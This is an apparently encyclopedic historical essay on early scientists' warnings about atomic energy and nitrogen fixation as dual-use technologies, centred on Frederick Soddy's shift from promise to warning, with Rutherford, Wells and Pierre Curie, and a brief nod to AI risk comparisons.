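# Early scientists' warnings about atomic energy and other dual-use technologies, and their comparison with AI risk

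## The energy in radioactive matter and what was missing to release it

Between 1903 and the Second World War, several of the scientists who studied radioactivity told the public that ordinary matter holds enormous energy, and that whoever learned to release it could remake or wreck civilisation. Most of them feared that governments would turn it into a weapon. A few also feared an accident that would destroy far more than the laboratory where it began. The English chemist Frederick Soddy, the New Zealand-born physicist Ernest Rutherford and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard are the best known of those who voiced these fears or tried to act on them. When the warnings began, nobody knew how to release the energy. Chemists in Berlin came upon a method in December 1938, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

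Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now give similar warnings about their own field, and writers on AI often look to the nuclear case for guidance. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recommends that history to people developing AI or synthetic biology today, but cautions that events need not run the same way twice. How far the comparison holds depends partly on how much the early scientists knew when they gave their warnings. They knew fairly well how much energy radioactive matter held, but for about 35 years they did not know how to release it.

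### Nitrogen, bread and explosives

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The term is recent, but chemists of the 1890s already had a clear example in nitrogen fixation. Wheat cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up more than three quarters of the air. The nitrogen must first be fixed, or bound into a compound such as ammonia or nitrate. Crops need fixed nitrogen to grow, and chemists need it to make gunpowder, nitroglycerine, TNT and most other explosives.

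The chemist William Crookes brought the subject before the public in 1898, as president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. His *Address of the President before the British Association* warned of a world shortage of wheat. He counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", a number that grew by more than six million a year. He reckoned that if every wheat-growing country planted all the land it could, the extra 100 million acres would feed the growing population only until 1931. After that, the same land would have to yield more, which would require fertiliser. Raising the average yield from 12.7 to 20 bushels an acre would take some 12 million tons of sodium nitrate a year. At that rate, the deposits in Chile, the only source large enough to matter, would last about four years.

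Crookes proposed taking nitrogen from the air. In 1892 he had shown that a strong electric current makes air burn and produces nitric acid. He calculated that with cheap electricity from Niagara Falls, a ton of artificial nitrate might cost £5, against £7 10s. for the Chilean product. He described the stakes in the racial language of his day, as the survival of the wheat-eating "Caucasian" peoples. He also knew that nitrates had military uses. He complained that a battleship's broadside throws away nitrogen that microbes took centuries to fix, and he listed the end of gunpowder among the losses that an exhausted supply would bring. In his address he treated the military use as a waste of fertiliser and another reason to hurry, but not as an objection to his remedy.

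The German chemist Fritz Haber developed the method that prevailed, combining nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia at high pressure and temperature over a catalyst, and had his decisive success in July 1909. *Making Ammonia* (Johnson, 2022) describes how Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch at the chemical company BASF then scaled up the process for industry. In August 1914 the Royal Navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, and the ammonia plant, according to a book review in American Scientist, switched from fertiliser to artillery explosives. By the spring of 1917 two giant plants were producing nitrate in bulk, so Germany could fight on despite the blockade.

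*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that fertiliser from Haber's process fed 48% of humanity in 2008, and linked the process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in the armed conflicts of the twentieth century. The second figure looks more like the total toll of the century's wars than a count of deaths caused by synthetic nitrogen, since the Allies made their explosives in the First World War largely from Chilean nitrate. Still, the two uses are beyond dispute, and contemporaries recognised them. *Nitrogen* (1920), an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, had "its uses in peace and war" in its title. Because both uses require the same ammonia and most of the same plant, nobody could have given the world Haber's fertiliser while withholding the means of making explosives.

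### What Rutherford and Soddy had worked out by 1903

Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 that uranium gives off weak rays that blacken a photographic plate through black paper. Marie Curie found that thorium does the same, and in 1898 she and her husband Pierre traced the unexpectedly strong rays from the ore pitchblende to two new elements, polonium and radium. Elements that emit such rays spontaneously are called radioactive, and radium was about two million times as radioactive as uranium. Physicists sorted the rays into three kinds. Alpha rays are heavy, positively charged particles, later identified as helium nuclei. Beta rays are electrons, and gamma rays resemble X-rays.

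The rays carry energy, and its source was not obvious. In his Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, Pierre Curie (1905) recalled two explanations that he and Marie Curie had considered from the start. The first was that space might be full of an unnoticed penetrating radiation, which radioactive substances catch and give out again. The second was that the substances might draw the energy from themselves, in which case they must be slowly changing into something else.

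Rutherford and Soddy, who worked together at McGill University in Montreal, argued that radioactive matter changes slowly. In *The Cause and Nature of Radioactivity, Part I*, Rutherford and Soddy (1902) reported separating from thorium a small, intensely active constituent, which they named thorium X. The thorium X gradually lost its activity while the remaining thorium recovered, indicating that the thorium was making a fresh supply. Thorium X also produced a radioactive gas, which left an active deposit on nearby surfaces. Each substance gave off rays in step with its production of the next one.

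Every stage follows the same law. In any given interval a fixed fraction of the atoms present will change, so the number remaining after a time *t* is *N* = *N*₀e^(−λ*t*), where *N*₀ is the number at the start and λ is a constant specific to the substance. λ is usually expressed as the half-life, the time in which half the atoms change. The half-life is about a minute for the gas from thorium, about four days for the gas from radium, 1,600 years for radium itself and 4.5 billion years for ordinary uranium. The historian Kragh (2012) points out in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* that under this law atoms do not age, so one that has lasted a million years is no more likely to break up tomorrow than one that formed this morning.

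Rutherford and Soddy (1903), in *Radioactive Change*, inferred from the form of the decay law that each atom breaks up alone. If two atoms had to meet before either could change, the rate would depend on how closely the atoms were packed, but it depends only on how many there are. Each atom throws out a charged particle and leaves behind an atom of a different element. Alchemists had sought this change, called transmutation, for centuries, and most chemists had given it up as impossible. French physicists resisted the theory for a time, though Curie in 1905 already judged it the more fruitful of his two explanations.

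### Working out the total

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat that radium gives off and found it to be about 100 calories per gram per hour. A calorie warms one gram of water by one degree Celsius, so every hour radium gives off enough heat to bring its own weight of water from freezing point to boiling point. Burning a gram of good coal yields about 7,000 calories in total. A gram of radium gives off more than that in three days, with no noticeable drop in its output.

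The total energy a gram of radium releases depends on its hourly output and on how long the supply lasts, which can be calculated from the modern value of the half-life. At 100 calories an hour, the gram releases about 877,000 calories in a year. Because the output falls exponentially as the radium decays, the total equals the initial yearly output multiplied by the average life of an atom, which is the half-life divided by 0.693, or about 2,300 years. The result is two billion calories, nearly 300,000 times the heat from the same weight of coal and about two million times the energy of the same weight of TNT.

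By 1903, nobody had observed radium long enough to see it decrease, so Rutherford and Soddy estimated its total energy from the energy of individual particles.

1. From the bending of alpha rays in magnetic and electric fields Rutherford had found their speed, about 25,000 kilometres a second, and the ratio of their charge to their mass. Together with J. J. Thomson's value for the charge, this gave each particle an energy of roughly 10⁻¹² joule.
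2. They took a gram of radium to contain about 10²⁰ atoms. If each atom expels one particle, the gram releases 10⁸ joules, or 24 million calories.
3. They knew of five successive stages in the decay, each with at least one particle. That raised the minimum to 100 million calories a gram, and they thought the true figure might lie between one and ten billion.
4. The most energetic chemical reaction known, weight for weight, was the union of hydrogen and oxygen, which yields about 4,000 calories per gram of water. Radioactive change therefore released at least 20,000 times as much, and perhaps a million times.

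They used the electric charge that the rays produced in air to estimate that a gram of radium gives off at least 15,000 calories a year. Dividing this by the 24 million calories that a gram would give off in all, they found that less than a milligram of each gram must change every year, and that radium could last only a few thousand years. The minerals that contain radium are far older, so it must be forming in them all the time.

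A layman who heard in 1903 that the atom held up to a million times the energy of any chemical reaction was given a sound estimate, even though some of Rutherford and Soddy's figures were far too low. A gram of radium contains 2.7 × 10²¹ atoms, 27 times as many as they assumed, and Curie and Laborde measured almost sixty times as much heat as the electrical estimate. These two errors had opposite effects on the calculated lifetime of radium and largely cancelled, so the result was close to the modern value. Complete decay of a gram of radium into lead releases about 3.6 billion calories, which is within the wide range they gave for the energy.

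Popular accounts compared the energy in radioactive matter with that of coal and dynamite. In a 1915 lecture that he reprinted in *Science and Life* (1920), Soddy said a pound of radioactive material held as much energy as 150 tons of coal. Modern constants give about twice that for uranium. A pound of uranium (454 grams) contains 1.15 × 10²⁴ atoms, and each releases 51.7 million electronvolts (MeV) as it decays to lead. The electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms; a carbon atom releases about four when it burns. Neutrinos, particles that pass through nearly everything, carry off about 4 MeV, which leaves 47.7 MeV per atom, or 8.8 × 10¹² joules for the pound. A tonne of coal yields 2.93 × 10¹⁰ joules, so the pound of uranium is equivalent to about 300 tonnes of coal.

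| One pound of material | Coal with the same energy | TNT with the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, complete decay into lead | about 300 tonnes | about 2,100 tonnes |
| Uranium-235, complete fission (200 MeV per atom) | about 1,270 tonnes | about 8,900 tonnes |

Soddy's figure of 150 tons of coal was thus half the correct value for decay, and about an eighth of the yield from fission, which he could not have known about. He underestimated the equivalent in explosives by even more. He told his audience that the pound could do the work of 150 tons of dynamite, which assumed that dynamite releases as much energy as coal. A ton of TNT releases only about a seventh as much energy as a ton of coal, because an explosive has to carry its own oxygen, while coal burns with oxygen from the air.

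### A store with no way in

All this required only observation. Curie and Laborde needed radium and a way to measure heat; Rutherford needed magnets, electrodes and a way to measure electric charge. To use the energy, someone would have had to release it faster, and every attempt to do so failed.

Uranium releases its energy too slowly to be of practical use. A pound of it, together with the products that build up in it, gives off about 1,400 joules a year, enough to warm a cup of water by a degree or so. It holds as much energy as 300 tonnes of coal, but will take billions of years to release it. Rutherford and Soddy reported that neither large temperature changes nor the most powerful chemical and physical agents had altered the rate of decay in any substance. Apparent exceptions turned out to have other explanations. For example, heating a platinum wire white-hot seemed to destroy the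 radioactive deposit on it, but their colleague Fanny Gates showed that the deposit had evaporated and settled, undiminished, on nearby surfaces. Rutherford and Soddy concluded that the decay process "lies wholly outside the sphere of known controllable forces".

Physicists learned only later why heat and chemical reagents did not change the rate of decay. Both act on an atom's outer electrons, with energies of a few electronvolts at most. Even at a thousand degrees, the typical thermal energy of an atom is only about a tenth of an electronvolt, while the forces that hold the nucleus together involve energies of millions of electronvolts. Gathering more radium in one place did not make its atoms decay any faster either, because the decay of one atom does not affect its neighbours, as the decay law of 1903 already implied.

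Rutherford and Soddy added that their principle applied only to the experimental knowledge of the day, and that it might "ultimately be found possible to control" the processes behind radioactivity. Several independent methods agreed on the amount of energy, but there was no evidence about whether it could be released, only the general experience that science advances. A forecaster could therefore name almost any date, and in 1915 Soddy allowed for anything from tomorrow to some centuries away.

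They also went beyond their measurements. Radioactive elements, they argued, resemble the others in their ordinary chemistry, so there was no reason to think that they alone hold such a store of energy. "Atomic energy", as they called it, was probably of the same order in every element and simply went unnoticed in those that do not change. They even suggested that it keeps the Sun shining. They were about half right. Energies of that order do bind the parts of every atom's nucleus, but whether any can be released depends on the element. The heaviest elements can release energy by splitting and the lightest by joining together, as hydrogen does in the Sun, while iron, in the middle, yields no net energy either way. The early talk of boundless power in any common stone came from this inference, although stone was a poor example.

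### From the nucleus to the chain reaction

In Manchester in 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin metal foils and found that about one in 8,000 bounced back from platinum. Rutherford explained in 1911 that this happens because nearly all the mass of an atom sits in a central, charged nucleus. The nucleus is some 10,000 times narrower than the atom, according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*. The energy that Rutherford and Soddy had measured comes from the nucleus.

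In 1919 Rutherford reported the first artificial transmutation. When he bombarded nitrogen with alpha particles, one occasionally entered a nitrogen nucleus and knocked out a hydrogen nucleus. Being able to change one element into another did not solve the problem of releasing atomic energy, though many had thought it would. A nucleus is 10,000 times narrower than its atom, so its area as a target is a hundred million times smaller, and it repels alpha particles because both are positively charged. Almost every alpha particle lost its energy to the surrounding electrons, and the few transmutations that occurred did not trigger others.

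Two experiments at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge changed the outlook in 1932. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used an electrical machine to accelerate hydrogen nuclei into lithium, splitting lithium nuclei into pairs of alpha particles. The energy released matched Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², though the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. In the same year, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, a particle about as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus but with no electric charge. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, so even a slow neutron can enter one.

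From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was splitting uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, but believed it was making new elements heavier than uranium. The mistake went uncorrected for four years. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin identified barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that a uranium nucleus can break into two large pieces when it absorbs a neutron. This process, called fission, releases about 200 MeV, some four times what the same atom would release by decaying all the way to lead.

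Fission releases neutrons as well as energy. If these neutrons split other nuclei, the process can become a chain reaction, in which each nuclear event sets off, on average, at least one more. Without the released neutrons, fission's greater energy per atom would not have been enough to release the stored energy, because experimenters would still have had to supply a neutron for each nucleus. In 1933, Szilard had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, but he did not know of any element in which it would work.

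Whether the reaction continues depends on the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If that average is 0.9, a single fission leads to about ten in all, and the series dies out. With an average of exactly one, the reaction runs at a steady rate, as it does in a power reactor. A similar condition applies to fires, and Crookes had encountered it in 1898. He explained that the flame in his electrified air did not spread through the atmosphere because it was cooler than the temperature at which nitrogen catches fire.

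If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions doubles at every step. Ten doublings turn one fission into about a thousand, and twenty into about a million, which still release far too little energy to notice. A kilogram of uranium-235, the rarer form of uranium that splits most readily, contains 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. After 70 doublings, fewer than one in a thousand of them have split. After 80, 2.4 × 10²⁴ have split, or 94% of the kilogram. In solid metal each step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second, and almost all of the energy is released in the last few. In a real bomb, the heat drives the metal apart before all the uranium has split.

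In theory, then, the missing piece was the number of neutrons that each fission releases. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris measured it and found that it was high enough for a chain reaction, a result *Nature* published on 22 April 1939. A very large engineering problem remained, because only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest is chemically identical to it. Ord puts the cost of separating the two at about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

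## Frederick Soddy's change from promise to warning, 1903 to 1921

Soddy is the most complete example of a scientist working out in public where his own discovery might lead. Nobody knew how to release the energy that he and Rutherford had measured, and for about ten years he treated this as a temporary problem. He told engineers, lecture audiences and readers of popular books that science would find a method, and that it would free people from want. But in November 1915 he told a socialist meeting in Aberdeen that he hoped nobody would find one yet. His view of the physics had barely changed, so something else must have changed his mind.

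### "One little step"

Soddy returned to England from Montreal in 1903 and took up what Sclove (1989), in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, describes as a parallel career explaining radioactivity to the public. His first article on the uses of radium, that July, dealt mostly with medicine and industry and mentioned transmuting elements at will only in its last paragraph. By 1906 his emphasis had shifted to power. Trenn (1979), in *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach*, quotes an address from that year, printed in the journal of the Institution of Electrical Engineers. Soddy said that a ton of uranium a year, costing less than £1,000, would yield more energy than all the electric supply stations of London, and that only "one little step, so easily anticipated in imagination" stood in the way.

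Soddy's estimate of the energy was reasonable. If a ton of uranium decayed to lead within a year, it would give off heat at an average rate of about 600 megawatts. Decaying naturally, the same ton and its accumulated decay products give off about a tenth of a watt. The little step therefore meant speeding up the decay about six billion times.

Soddy was confident that chemists could learn to transmute elements because it already happened in nature. Radium transmuted on its own in the laboratory, and the heat of the stars suggested to him that transmutation happened much faster elsewhere. In 1906 he thought chemists had only to imitate the process, improve it and control it, as they had done with other processes. A little later he conceded that they had no hint of how to begin.

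That concession comes in *The Interpretation of Radium*, a book based on public lectures Soddy gave in Glasgow in 1908. It was translated into several languages, and its best-known image is of people who thaw the poles, make deserts fertile and turn the Earth into "one smiling Garden of Eden". Sclove points out that in the first edition Soddy was describing the past, though readers usually take the passage for a forecast. Soddy wondered whether some forgotten race had mastered atomic energy long ago, and whether the philosopher's stone, the alchemists' tail-eating serpent and the biblical Fall of Man were garbled memories of it. A single mistake might then have put nature back in control and ended that civilisation. Later editions replaced the mistake with "some unknown reason".

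The book in which Soddy promised Eden included a ruined world too, though he placed the ruin in prehistory and presented the idea as harmless speculation. He had also remarked, in 1903 and 1904, that atomic energy might be enough to destroy the Earth. He had therefore considered disaster well before 1915, but until the war it was only a minor part of what he told the public.

### Living on capital

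Before the war, Soddy worried about the fuel supply. British writers had argued since the 1860s about whether the country's coal would run out. Soddy heard more about the subject from George Beilby, an industrial chemist who campaigned against wasting fuel. Beilby helped to create Soddy's post at Glasgow in 1904 and became his father-in-law in 1908.

Soddy (1912), in *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, explained the worry in terms of income and capital. Until recently, people had lived on the sunlight that reached them each year, through crops, animals, wind and water. Now they were spending an inheritance from the remote past, in the form of coal. He treated Crookes's wheat famine as an early, local case of the same shortage. Crops can't use nitrogen from the air because its atoms are tightly bound in pairs, and separating them takes energy, so fertiliser was best understood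 as nitrogen plus energy. A factory that fixed nitrogen with coal-driven dynamos would conserve Chile's nitrate beds by using up coal instead.

Soddy called the popular belief that some future genius would find a substitute for coal "pernicious", because science cannot create energy, only find and use up existing stores. Deeper mines would delay the end of the coal supply only until digging out the coal took about as much energy as it contained.

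Only the atom held a store of energy large enough to change this. Soddy wrote that a single ton of uranium or thorium would do the work of a million tons of coal. At that rate, the several hundred tons of thorium that gas mantle manufacturers were already using each year could have replaced several hundred million tons of coal. His later figure of 150 tons of coal per pound is only a third as high, but the difference does not affect the argument.

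In a passage Trenn quotes from the end of the same essay, Soddy expects an "inevitable coming struggle" for the sources of energy and says that each year brings it closer. In 1912, then, he feared that nations would fight because energy was scarce. He saw atomic energy as the solution and thought researchers had a duty to hurry.

### The war that Wells made from Soddy's book

The novelist H. G. Wells read Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* and in 1913 began turning it into fiction. He dedicated *The World Set Free* (1914) to the book and acknowledged that he owed "long passages" to its eleventh chapter. Scientific American's reviewer traced the novel's bomb to Soddy in a 1914 notice that the magazine now titles *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*.

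The story opens with a Professor Rufus, clearly modelled on Soddy, who lectures in Edinburgh on a bottle of uranium oxide and ends by predicting that the deserts and the poles will be transformed. In 1933 a chemist called Holsten makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate at will. He walks about London feeling as if he had handed loaded revolvers to a nursery. That evening he considers leaving the result unpublished because others could do harm with it, and wonders whether a secret society of wise men could guard it until the world was ready. He gives up the idea because he thinks somebody else would make the discovery within twenty years even if he burned his papers.

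In Wells's novel, the first disaster comes from the peaceful use of atomic energy. Atomic engines enter industry in 1953 and are so cheap to run that they ruin the coal and oil companies and put millions out of work. The engines also produce gold as waste, so currencies collapse too. The narrator explains, "There was no scheme for the distribution of this vast new wealth." Soddy spent the second half of his life on the problem of how to distribute wealth.

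War follows in 1956. One side destroys the allied headquarters in Paris, and a French airman flies to Berlin and drops atomic bombs by hand over the side of his aeroplane. Other governments join in because each fears being attacked first, and by the spring of 1959 nearly two hundred places are on fire. Wells gives two reasons why such a war must end differently from earlier ones. The first is that the power to destroy had kept growing while the power to escape had not. The second is that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, so even a small band of malcontents could use it.

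Wells based his fictional bomb on the law of radioactive decay. Its explosive, an invented element called Carolinum, has a half-life of seventeen days, so once detonated it keeps exploding, at half the strength after seventeen days and a sixty-fourth after 102. It melts into the ground and becomes a small volcano that scatters radioactive mud. Wells did not know about nuclear chain reactions, so his bomb explodes for weeks or longer, while a real atomic explosion ends almost at once. He did foresee that such weapons would leave the ground dangerous long after the fighting.

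The novel ends hopefully. A French ambassador named Leblanc persuades the surviving rulers to meet at Brissago, above Lake Maggiore, and the shock of the bombs leads them to accept a single world government. Wells later called this an "epidemic of sanity". In a 1921 preface he admitted that the First World War had brought no such change, only a feeble League of Nations, and he wondered whether the disaster had been too small or too slow to cause one.

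Sclove reports that Soddy read the novel and praised it. By the end of 1915, Soddy had described a war much like the one in its middle chapters and explained why he did not believe its last chapters.

### The Aberdeen address of November 1915

Soddy moved to a professorship at Aberdeen in 1914, and the war soon took most of his students. He worked on naval and chemical problems for the government and enjoyed the technical side, but came to feel that the work was futile. His lectures took time to change. In May 1915 he still told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that atomic energy might give anyone who wanted it "a private sun of his own", a line that Trenn quotes from the manuscript.

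Six months later, on 17 November, Soddy gave an address titled "Physical Force: Man's Servant or His Master?" to the Aberdeen branch of the Independent Labour Party. In much of the address, which he reprinted in *Science and Life*, he explains energy to people without scientific training. His argument about war comes in the second half.

Soddy began by predicting that researchers would release atomic energy when they learned to transmute elements at will. Judging by the past record of science, he had no doubt that they would. He thought it might take them years, or possibly centuries, and that it was unlikely but conceivable that someone would do it almost at once. He believed it would be a magnificent achievement, but he trusted that it would not come "until it is clearly understood what is involved".

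Soddy said a pound of radioactive material could replace 150 tons of coal as fuel, a prospect he called splendid, or 150 tons of dynamite as an explosive. He asked the audience to imagine the war then going on in France being fought with such an explosive. If the discovery came tomorrow, he said, there would be time to perfect it "for the use or destruction" of the next generation.

Soddy thought that growing horror and certain ruin for both sides might make wars less frequent, but would not end them. He had heard for years versions of the argument that nobody would dare to fight with such weapons. In 1900 a professor of history had assured him that there would never be another war. Others had trusted in international trade and credit, which he compared to a cobweb stretched in front of a tiger. Some had believed that modern science had already made war impossible. It had not, and Soddy concluded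 that no future invention, "however world-shattering", would do so by itself.

Soddy's inference is weaker than he made it sound, because a weapon thousands of times stronger might prevent a war that machine guns and high explosive did not. But he did not have to prove that it would fail, because his opponents' case required fear to prevent war every time, and the evidence in 1915 was against them. His more cautious statement, that war would become rarer without disappearing, fits what has happened since 1945 better than Wells's ending does.

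Almost no outcome could have contradicted the address's forecast of dates. Hiroshima came thirty years after the speech, about a generation, but Soddy had mentioned the next generation only as a possibility. He was also wrong that transmutation would be the key to releasing atomic energy, since Rutherford transmuted nitrogen four years after the speech and got no useful energy from it.

Soddy told the meeting to leave aside the abolition of war in general. Wars have as many causes as illnesses do, he argued, and no doctor talks of abolishing disease in general. He asked first how to prevent wars like the one then being fought, in which a nation with no irreconcilable quarrel had adopted force as a principle, and he left what he called racial wars to a later generation. He had no scheme for preventing even the first kind, but he said it was everybody's duty to spend their lives and brains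 on thinking it out.

Nitrogen fixation played a large part in Soddy's change of mind. In the address he claimed that Germany had waited to start the war until its chemists had perfected the process, because without it the country would have run out of explosives. The dates do not fit this claim well, since the German ammonia plant turned to explosives only after the British blockade had begun. But Germany did use the process to make explosives for shells, only three years after Soddy's 1912 essay had described it as industry's response to the coming shortage of fertiliser.

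Sclove quotes another talk from that year, in which Soddy told the Workers' Educational Association that nobody could pretend the control of atomic energy would be a blessing at the present stage of human development. Soddy said people had received the earlier gifts of science in the spirit of "predatory chieftains", and that the effect of new ones would be "annihilating" unless moral progress caught up. He saw no sign of that happening.

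### From depopulation to a share of the blame

Soddy's most extreme warning is two sentences in an article on the chemistry of radioactive elements in the *Aberdeen University Review* of February 1917. He had been explaining how lead could be turned into gold. Removing an alpha particle from the lead atom would give mercury, removing a beta particle would then give thallium, and removing another alpha particle would give gold. Nobody could do this, and for anyone who could, the energy would be worth far more than the gold. War would then no longer be a "lingering agony", unless people had found a better use for science in the meantime. Whoever controlled the energy could rapidly empty any chosen region of the world of its people, "or the whole of it if necessary". He gave no calculation for this, and the figure of 150 tons of dynamite to the pound does not by itself show that the whole world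 could be depopulated.

Soddy never stopped believing in the promise of atomic energy. The opening essay of *Science and Life*, which he revised in the months after the armistice, still describes a world with unlimited energy as "a veritable Garden of Eden" and still entertains the idea of a lost race that had mastered atomic energy. But he now first asked whether it was so certain that man was ripe for such an increase in power. Even leaving war aside, he doubted that the society of his day would use the opportunity to produce anything except "more millionaires and more slums". In a note added to the 1917 article, which he reprinted in the same book, he described a further danger. Governments had learned from the war that whoever wants to rule the world must first rule science, and he expected politicians and financiers to bring researchers under their control.

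Soddy won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and collected it in Stockholm on 10 December 1922. The proposer of the toast had touched on the darker side of scientific progress, and Soddy (1922) replied in his *Banquet speech* by accepting "my own share of responsibility and blame". He did not mention the atom, though people sometimes quote the line as a confession about it. He admitted that scientists had not known what their work was doing to the way people lived, and said that for a scientist this charge of ignorance was worse than a charge of crime. He asked for a "remorseless re-examination of the foundations of society", of the kind physicists had given to matter, and allowed that it might come too late. He did not express regret for any discovery or suggest that anyone should stop making them.

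### Why the warning led to monetary reform

By then Soddy's own arguments had led him to a dilemma. Civilisation might destroy itself with atomic energy, but without it, civilisation would use up its coal and return to living on each year's sunlight. According to Trenn, Soddy wanted the discovery to wait until society was mature enough for it, but could not want it to wait for ever.

Withholding the discovery, as Holsten had considered, was one way to gain time, but it conflicted with Soddy's view of science. In *Science and Life* he called science a working communism, in which everyone publishes and shares, and wrote that secrecy "of any kind would destroy its fertility". In 1915 he had said that science would not stand still in any case. Trenn writes that Soddy "dragged his scientific feet" after Rutherford's transmutation of 1919, but one chemist's reluctance could not hold up a whole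 field. If the discovery was coming, the task was to prepare society for it.

He came to money by a fairly short route:

1. Wealth depends on available energy, and science had multiplied the energy available to each person many times over.
2. Poverty had survived all the same, and the new powers had gone first to a small number of owners and then into the war. Production was therefore not the problem. Distribution was.
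3. Money governs distribution, and money is only a claim on wealth. Coal and wheat obey the laws of physics, but a bank can create new claims by lending, whether or not anyone has produced anything to match them.
4. The result was a cycle of inflation, slump and war, in which society periodically destroyed the abundance it did not know how to share out. As long as that lasted, atomic energy would go the same way as nitrogen.

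Soddy proposed tying the quantity of money to an index of average prices. If a country's output grows by a tenth while the quantity of money and the speed at which people spend it stay the same, average prices fall by about 9%. Anyone who lives on a fixed interest payment can then buy more without having done anything, and Soddy thought this unfair to the people whose work had raised the output. Under his scheme, the state would issue new money until prices returned to their earlier level, and would withdraw money if prices rose. He set this out in *Cartesian Economics* (1922) and several later books.

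The proposal was less eccentric than Soddy's fellow chemists thought, and he lost much of his standing among them because of it. Irving Fisher, an economist at Yale, had similar ideas before the war, and John Maynard Keynes argued for a managed currency in the 1920s. Wells also admired Soddy's economics, but the two disagreed about why the monetary system hadn't changed. Soddy believed that powerful people deliberately kept it as it was, while Wells blamed fear, habit and stupidity.

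It is unclear whether monetary reform could have made atomic energy safe. Soddy's plan could work only if bad money was a main cause of war, and neither his 1915 address nor Trenn's account of his economics establishes that. In Aberdeen he had blamed the war on a nation that worshipped force, and had said that the causes of war were as varied as those of disease. A few years later he was proposing monetary reform as the remedy for most of them. The other half of the dilemma, the exhaustion of fuel, is also less convincing now. In 1912 he estimated that the world's fuel would last perhaps a century or two, and more than a century later coal is still plentiful.

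### Energy or imagination

Soddy linked his warning to his interest in economics. In the week after Japan's surrender in 1945, he wrote that during the First World War he had often expressed the "fervent hope" that the discovery would not be made until nations had learned to use science well. He also wrote that the war had driven him to study economics. He was recalling events from thirty years earlier, but his 1915 address supports the claim about his hope.

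Historians explain Soddy's change differently. Trenn, writing in the *British Journal for the History of Science*, attributes it to his thinking about energy. Soddy understood radium, wheat, coal and wages all in terms of energy, and when he left chemistry for banking, he was still pursuing that subject in the field where he thought things were going wrong. This explanation refutes the old view that he simply lost his judgment around 1919. It is less helpful in explaining his change in 1915, because his reasoning about energy was complete by 1912, and at that time he took it as a reason to hurry.

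Sclove argues in *Science, Technology, & Human Values* that knowing about atomic energy cannot have been enough to cause Soddy's concern, because Rutherford had the same measurements and never became similarly concerned. Sclove looks for the explanation in things that scientists do not usually put in their papers.

In lectures at McGill in 1900 and 1901, Soddy dismissed the alchemists' attempts at transmutation as a "mental aberration". Then he learned from the physicists there that atoms might have parts, went back to the old texts, and wrote an unpublished paper that named transmutation as the ultimate goal of chemistry. Soon afterwards he found that thorium transmutes spontaneously, and he later remembered feeling "chosen from all chemists of all ages". Sclove dates the paper before this discovery, while other historians had dated it after, and he admits that his evidence is not conclusive.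 If he is right, Soddy had made transmutation a personal mission before he knew that it released energy.

Soddy came to politics later, through his wife's family, who argued about votes for women and Irish home rule, and through Glasgow, where the unions were in revolt. Wells's novel then gave him a detailed picture of what atomic war might be like. Sclove thinks the outbreak of a real war was decisive for Soddy, because it let him compare the professor's promise of peace with Wells's prediction of bombs.

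This explains the timing better than Trenn's single thread does, though the evidence for its parts is uneven. Soddy did not mention Wells in the Aberdeen address, and he had spoken of the energy's power to destroy ten years before the novel came out. Sclove's suggestion that Soddy's marriage in 1908 set off a longing for immortality, which then appeared in the book on radium, is guesswork, as Sclove acknowledges. The best-documented cause is that Soddy had watched a process meant for feeding people become a source of explosives. Both historians mention this, and Soddy raised it himself in the address.

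## What other scientists feared in war and what they proposed, 1905 to 1936

Soddy spent much of his life on the question of what people would do with atomic energy, but most other scientists who raised it gave it only a few lines, usually near the end of a lecture about something else. Pierre Curie did so in 1905, Rutherford in 1916, and three others between 1920 and 1936. All five thought people might do great harm with the new knowledge. They differed over what to do about it, and two suggested nothing. In the 1920s, a wider dispute about gas, aircraft and biology produced bolder proposals, including closing every physics and chemistry laboratory for ten years.

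### Curie's trust in the balance

Pierre and Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Becquerel, but Pierre did not give his Nobel lecture until 6 June 1905, before the Academy of Sciences in Stockholm. The first danger he described was medical. A man who carries a small glass ampoule with a few centigrams of radium salt in his pocket for a few hours will feel nothing, but fifteen days later his skin will redden, and then a sore will form that is very hard to heal. Longer exposure could paralyse or kill him. Curie also warned that radium might become very dangerous "in criminal hands", and asked whether mankind was ready to profit from the secrets of nature or would only be harmed by them.

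Curie had just been talking about burns, so the criminal he had in mind may have been a poisoner. He did not mention speeding up the release of energy, or any weapon made from radium, so his warning does not read as a forecast of the atomic bomb. He brought up war only in a comparison with Alfred Nobel's explosives, which he said had let people do wonderful work but were also a terrible means of destruction for the "great criminals" who lead nations into war. He ended by agreeing with Nobel that new discoveries would bring more good than harm.

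Curie's only argument for this belief was the example of explosives, and he did not estimate how much good or harm they had done. It is reasonable to expect more good than harm overall as long as each harm is limited, because later benefits can then make up for it. Dynamite's harms are limited in this way, since no single explosion stops engineers elsewhere from digging tunnels. But if a weapon ended civilisation in one war, few people would be left to enjoy the benefits. In 1905 Curie had little reason to think radium could be that destructive, though Soddy had already remarked that atomic energy might be enough to destroy the Earth.

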